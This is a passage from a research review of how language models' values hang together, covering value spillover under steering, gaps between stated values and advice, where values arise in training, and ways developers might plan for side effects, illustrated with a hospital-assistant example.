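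Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models and that the models do more than repeat biases from their training. The models' choices are consistent, but a model that ranked outcomes by how favorably people write about them would also make consistent choices, without cycles. The rankings also became more similar as models got larger, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data.

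GPT-4o's choices implied an exchange rate of roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. But the prompt asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and didn't say that choosing one group meant letting the other die. The answers may therefore reflect which piece of news the model rates higher rather than whose lives it would sacrifice.

Trade-offs between Schwartz's values look less orderly. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) tests models on moral dilemmas. Several models chose tradition over conformity 70% of the time and conformity over stimulation 80% of the time. With equal spreads, the formula above predicts they would choose tradition over stimulation about 91% of the time, but they did so only 50% of the time.

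*The Staircase of Ethics* attributes this to cues in the dilemmas, where stimulation might appear as freedom in one and rebellion in another. This would also explain why Mazeika and colleagues found so few cycles, because each of their outcomes is a fixed sentence that means much the same in every comparison. Values are more abstract, and a model can rank sentences consistently without ranking values consistently.

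### Whether priorities survive a change of task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test while varying what the model was writing. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices in total between countries or outcomes, either within a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or without any task.

Models mostly kept the same ranking between categories, but the ranking within a category varied a lot. The exchange rates between outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47. Changing the task had a far larger effect than rewording the prompt or raising the temperature.

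In the country test, the most capable model was also the most sensitive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its preferences significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B in 15. Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency increases with capability, so the two studies suggest that a more capable model may be both more consistent within one setting and more responsive to a change of setting. With only five models, the evidence for this is weak.

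Some of this variation is compatible with coherent values. A video script is in the user's voice, and a good writer adapts to the speaker. But Trhlik and colleagues argue that a safety test in one setting offers limited assurance about another, and the same applies to spillover. The order of the circle could hold across tasks while the size of the spillover changes. If steering toward power lowered universalism by 5 points in news articles and 12 points in Reddit posts, the circle would predict the direction correctly both times, but a developer who had tested only news articles would underestimate the drop in Reddit posts.

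### Whether stated values lead to action

Ye and colleagues note in their review of psychological tests for models that values from questionnaires often differ from those in open-ended answers. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) measured this gap for Schwartz's ten values. For each of 4,941 requests for advice, GPT-4o stated whether a good answer should encourage or discourage each value. It then wrote the advice, and a judge checked which values the advice supported.

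GPT-4o's agreement score was 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random labels score about 0.30. The score fell to 0.42 when GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering. Two of the three other models also did worse after reasoning, and only Gemini 3 Flash improved.

The scoring probably exaggerates the gap. It counts a mismatch when a model's stated values include benevolence but its advice doesn't touch on it, although a few sentences of advice can hardly express ten values. Power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice, while security and universalism were more likely to carry over. A test of spillover could therefore give different results for reasoning and for advice. For example, steering toward power might bring achievement into a model's reasoning without changing the advice that users see.

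In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model works harder for outcomes it prefers. They first confirmed that seven models ranked outcomes consistently, and that these rankings predicted 94% of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the texts written for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

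The models could have done better work, since judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. The models also didn't ignore the promises, because texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts that had no cause attached. But the models' preferences didn't act as incentives. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did match their donation advice and refusals, so the link between preferences and action seems to depend on the kind of action.

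A neat pattern of circular spillover in questionnaire answers is weak evidence about a model's behavior. To show that the spillover extends to behavior, the same steering has to shift several values in the predicted order when the model gives advice or carries out a task.

### Value systems built from models' own text

The tests that use Schwartz's values all assume that his list fits models. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, instead started from text written by models. They extracted the values expressed in the text and measured them in 33 models, each under 21 prompts that anchored it to different values. They then used statistical analysis to group the values into five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

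Because the prompts anchored the models to values, the correlations between these factors partly measure spillover. They also place the factors in a circle, with rule-following opposite risk-taking, much as Schwartz's theory places conservation opposite openness to change. However, five factors have only ten correlations between them, so this is an easy test to pass.

The results only partly match Schwartz's theory. Rationality is not one of his ten values, although some researchers have added objectivity to the list. Social responsibility resembles self-transcendence, which lies between openness and conservation, so it should have little relation to risk-taking, but in the models the two were negatively correlated. If this holds more widely, steering a model toward adventure could make it less concerned about other people, which his theory doesn't predict.

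The five factors fitted the models' answers better than Schwartz's values did on one standard measure, scoring 0.68, compared with 0.56 for his four groups and 0.23 for his ten values. Researchers usually want at least 0.90, so none of the three fits well. Schwartz's values did slightly better on another common measure. The comparison also favored the five factors, because the researchers had built them from half of the same data but assigned each extracted value to one of Schwartz's by similarity of meaning.

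### Where the values arise in training

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* follows the values of one model, Olmo 3 7B, through its training. This is possible because the model's developers released the training data and a version of the model from every stage. The test has 43,960 questions, each of which sets two of 265 everyday values against each other.

Instruction tuning and preference training produced the largest changes, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers changed little. Instruction tuning raised values related to safety, such as age-appropriateness, and preference training lowered them again, although the developers did not intend this.

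Many of these values moved together because refusing the request was often the strongest way to support them in the test, so a model that refused more would score higher on all of them. The values remained linked even on a new set of questions designed to avoid refusals. Inside the models, most of the differences between values lay along two directions, one from safe to unsafe and the other from emotion to logic.

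Training can therefore produce broad spillover unrelated to the circle. A general shift toward caution might also explain why social responsibility and risk-taking are opposed in the five-factor system, which covers only instruction-tuned models.

Rozen and colleagues leave open whether models learn the circle in pretraining or later. Abootorabi and colleagues' results for base models suggest that models learn it in pretraining, and that later training shifts the model's priorities and blurs their order. Repeating the value-anchoring test on each version of Olmo would be a good way to check this.

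### Whether spillover is an error

Researchers disagree about whether spillover is good, and their measures reflect this. Abootorabi and colleagues write that a stable intervention should strengthen related values and suppress conflicting ones. Chen and Shen call the joint movement of values a tax, and Yang and colleagues call increases in other values leakage. An edit that changed only its target would have no leakage, but it would score zero on Abootorabi and colleagues' measure of transfer.

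A hospital might want its medical assistant to put more weight on security, so that it checks for drug interactions and sends urgent cases to a doctor. According to the circle, this should also raise conformity and power and lower self-direction, stimulation and universalism. The assistant might become more deferential to doctors and less willing to support a patient who wants a second opinion or a new treatment. The hospital didn't ask for these changes, so it would see the spillover as an error.

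Actual spillover may be stranger than the theory predicts. Han and colleagues' security prompt raised self-direction, which the theory places directly opposite security, more than it raised security itself. A hospital that relied on the theory would have checked for the wrong side effect.

One argument for allowing spillover is that values can conflict. Suppose a patient wants to stop taking a medicine because of its side effects. An assistant that gives top priority to both safety and the patient's free choice has no clear answer, and small differences in wording may change what it recommends. Bardi and colleagues argue that in people, such conflicts eventually weaken one of the two values. An edit that raises security while holding self-direction fixed may make the model's advice unpredictable. Ye, Zhang and colleagues found that models whose values were more consistent across two sets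 of prompts also tended to be safer (a correlation of 0.73), though this doesn't show that the consistency made them safer.

However, settling a conflict doesn't require the opposing value to fall. Suppose the assistant scores each piece of advice by adding up what it does for safety and for free choice, multiplied by how much weight each value has:

| Advice | Safety | Free choice | Total with safety at 1.0 | Total with safety at 1.5 |
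|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep taking it until you see a doctor | 3 | 1 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Here is how to stop | 1 | 3 | 4.6 | 5.1 |

Raising the weight of safety from 1.0 to 1.5 changes the assistant's recommendation, even though the weight of free choice is 1.2 in both columns of totals. The assistant's trade-offs are still consistent.

This suggests a way to separate the two views. When the values really conflict, giving safety more weight means accepting some loss of free choice. When safety isn't at stake, such as when a patient is choosing between two equally safe exercise plans, the assistant has no reason to become less supportive of the patient's preference. Spillover in such cases is an error on either view. Most existing tests don't distinguish these cases from real conflicts.

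Researchers could also test whether precise edits make a model inconsistent. They could raise security in two copies of a model, hold the other values fixed in only one of them, and count how often each copy's choices form cycles. The models Nie and colleagues trained would be a good start, because their training changed one value while keeping the others nearly constant.

### Spillover that a developer can plan for

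If spillover follows the circle, the hospital knows which changes to test for before it releases the assistant. It can also try to cancel them with smaller pushes on other values. How well this works depends on how much of each push's effect falls on its target value.

Suppose a push of strength 1 toward any value raises that value by 1 point. Half of that increase is specific to the value, and the other half comes from a cosine curve that spans the whole circle. The table shows the resulting changes for security and the combination of pushes that would raise security alone by 1 point, assuming the effects add up.

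| Value | Change from pushing security alone | Push needed to change only security |
|---|---|---|
| Security | +1.00 | +1.67 |
| Power, conformity | +0.40 | −0.27 |
| Achievement, tradition | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| Hedonism, benevolence | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| Stimulation, universalism | −0.40 | +0.27 |
| Self-direction | −0.50 | +0.33 |

The hospital has to push harder on security and slightly on everything else. If less of the effect were specific to security, the pushes would have to be larger, and strong steering can damage a model. If none of it were specific, the spillover would be perfectly circular, which is the easiest kind to predict, but the hospital could not raise security alone. Adding cosine curves around the same circle always gives another cosine curve, so any combination that raised security would also raise power and conformity, or lower values on the other side.

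When spillover is diffuse, like the leakage from ConVA, a developer can't use the theory to predict which values will move. The developer has to test all of them, and the results may not hold for another model or task.

Some spillover that doesn't follow the circle is still predictable from data. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* recorded how often each internal feature raised, lowered or didn't change a value in 100 roles. The proportions were similar in 25 new roles, where each feature's average similarity was between 0.66 and 0.99. These figures overstate how predictable the side effects are, because the measure is high whenever a feature usually doesn't change a value. But they suggest that a developer could learn the side effects of steering a particular model from one set of tests and expect many of them to recur.

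A developer may be able to roughly forecast how fine-tuning will change a model's values before training starts. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* predicts which values will rise most by comparing the training examples with directions for each value inside the model. The predictions were generally better than chance, and 1% of the examples gave similar results to the full set. When the training data was faulty code, the model's activations gave a moderately good forecast, but the meaning of the text alone did not. Much of this success may come from predicting whether the model will become more or less cautious overall, so the method is better at warning of a broad shift than at showing that one value will move alone.

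A developer can also specify every value instead of editing one. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly, which reduced its political bias and carried over to new scenarios. With a full set of targets, any departure counts as an error, but someone has to decide how much the medical assistant should value self-direction. Rakshit and colleagues instead compared finished replies with a target profile and had a model rewrite those that didn't match. This improved agreement with the profile more reliably than correcting the model's reasoning. With this method, the hospital would check whether the assistant's advice still supports patients' choices, regardless of how the model's internal values had changed.
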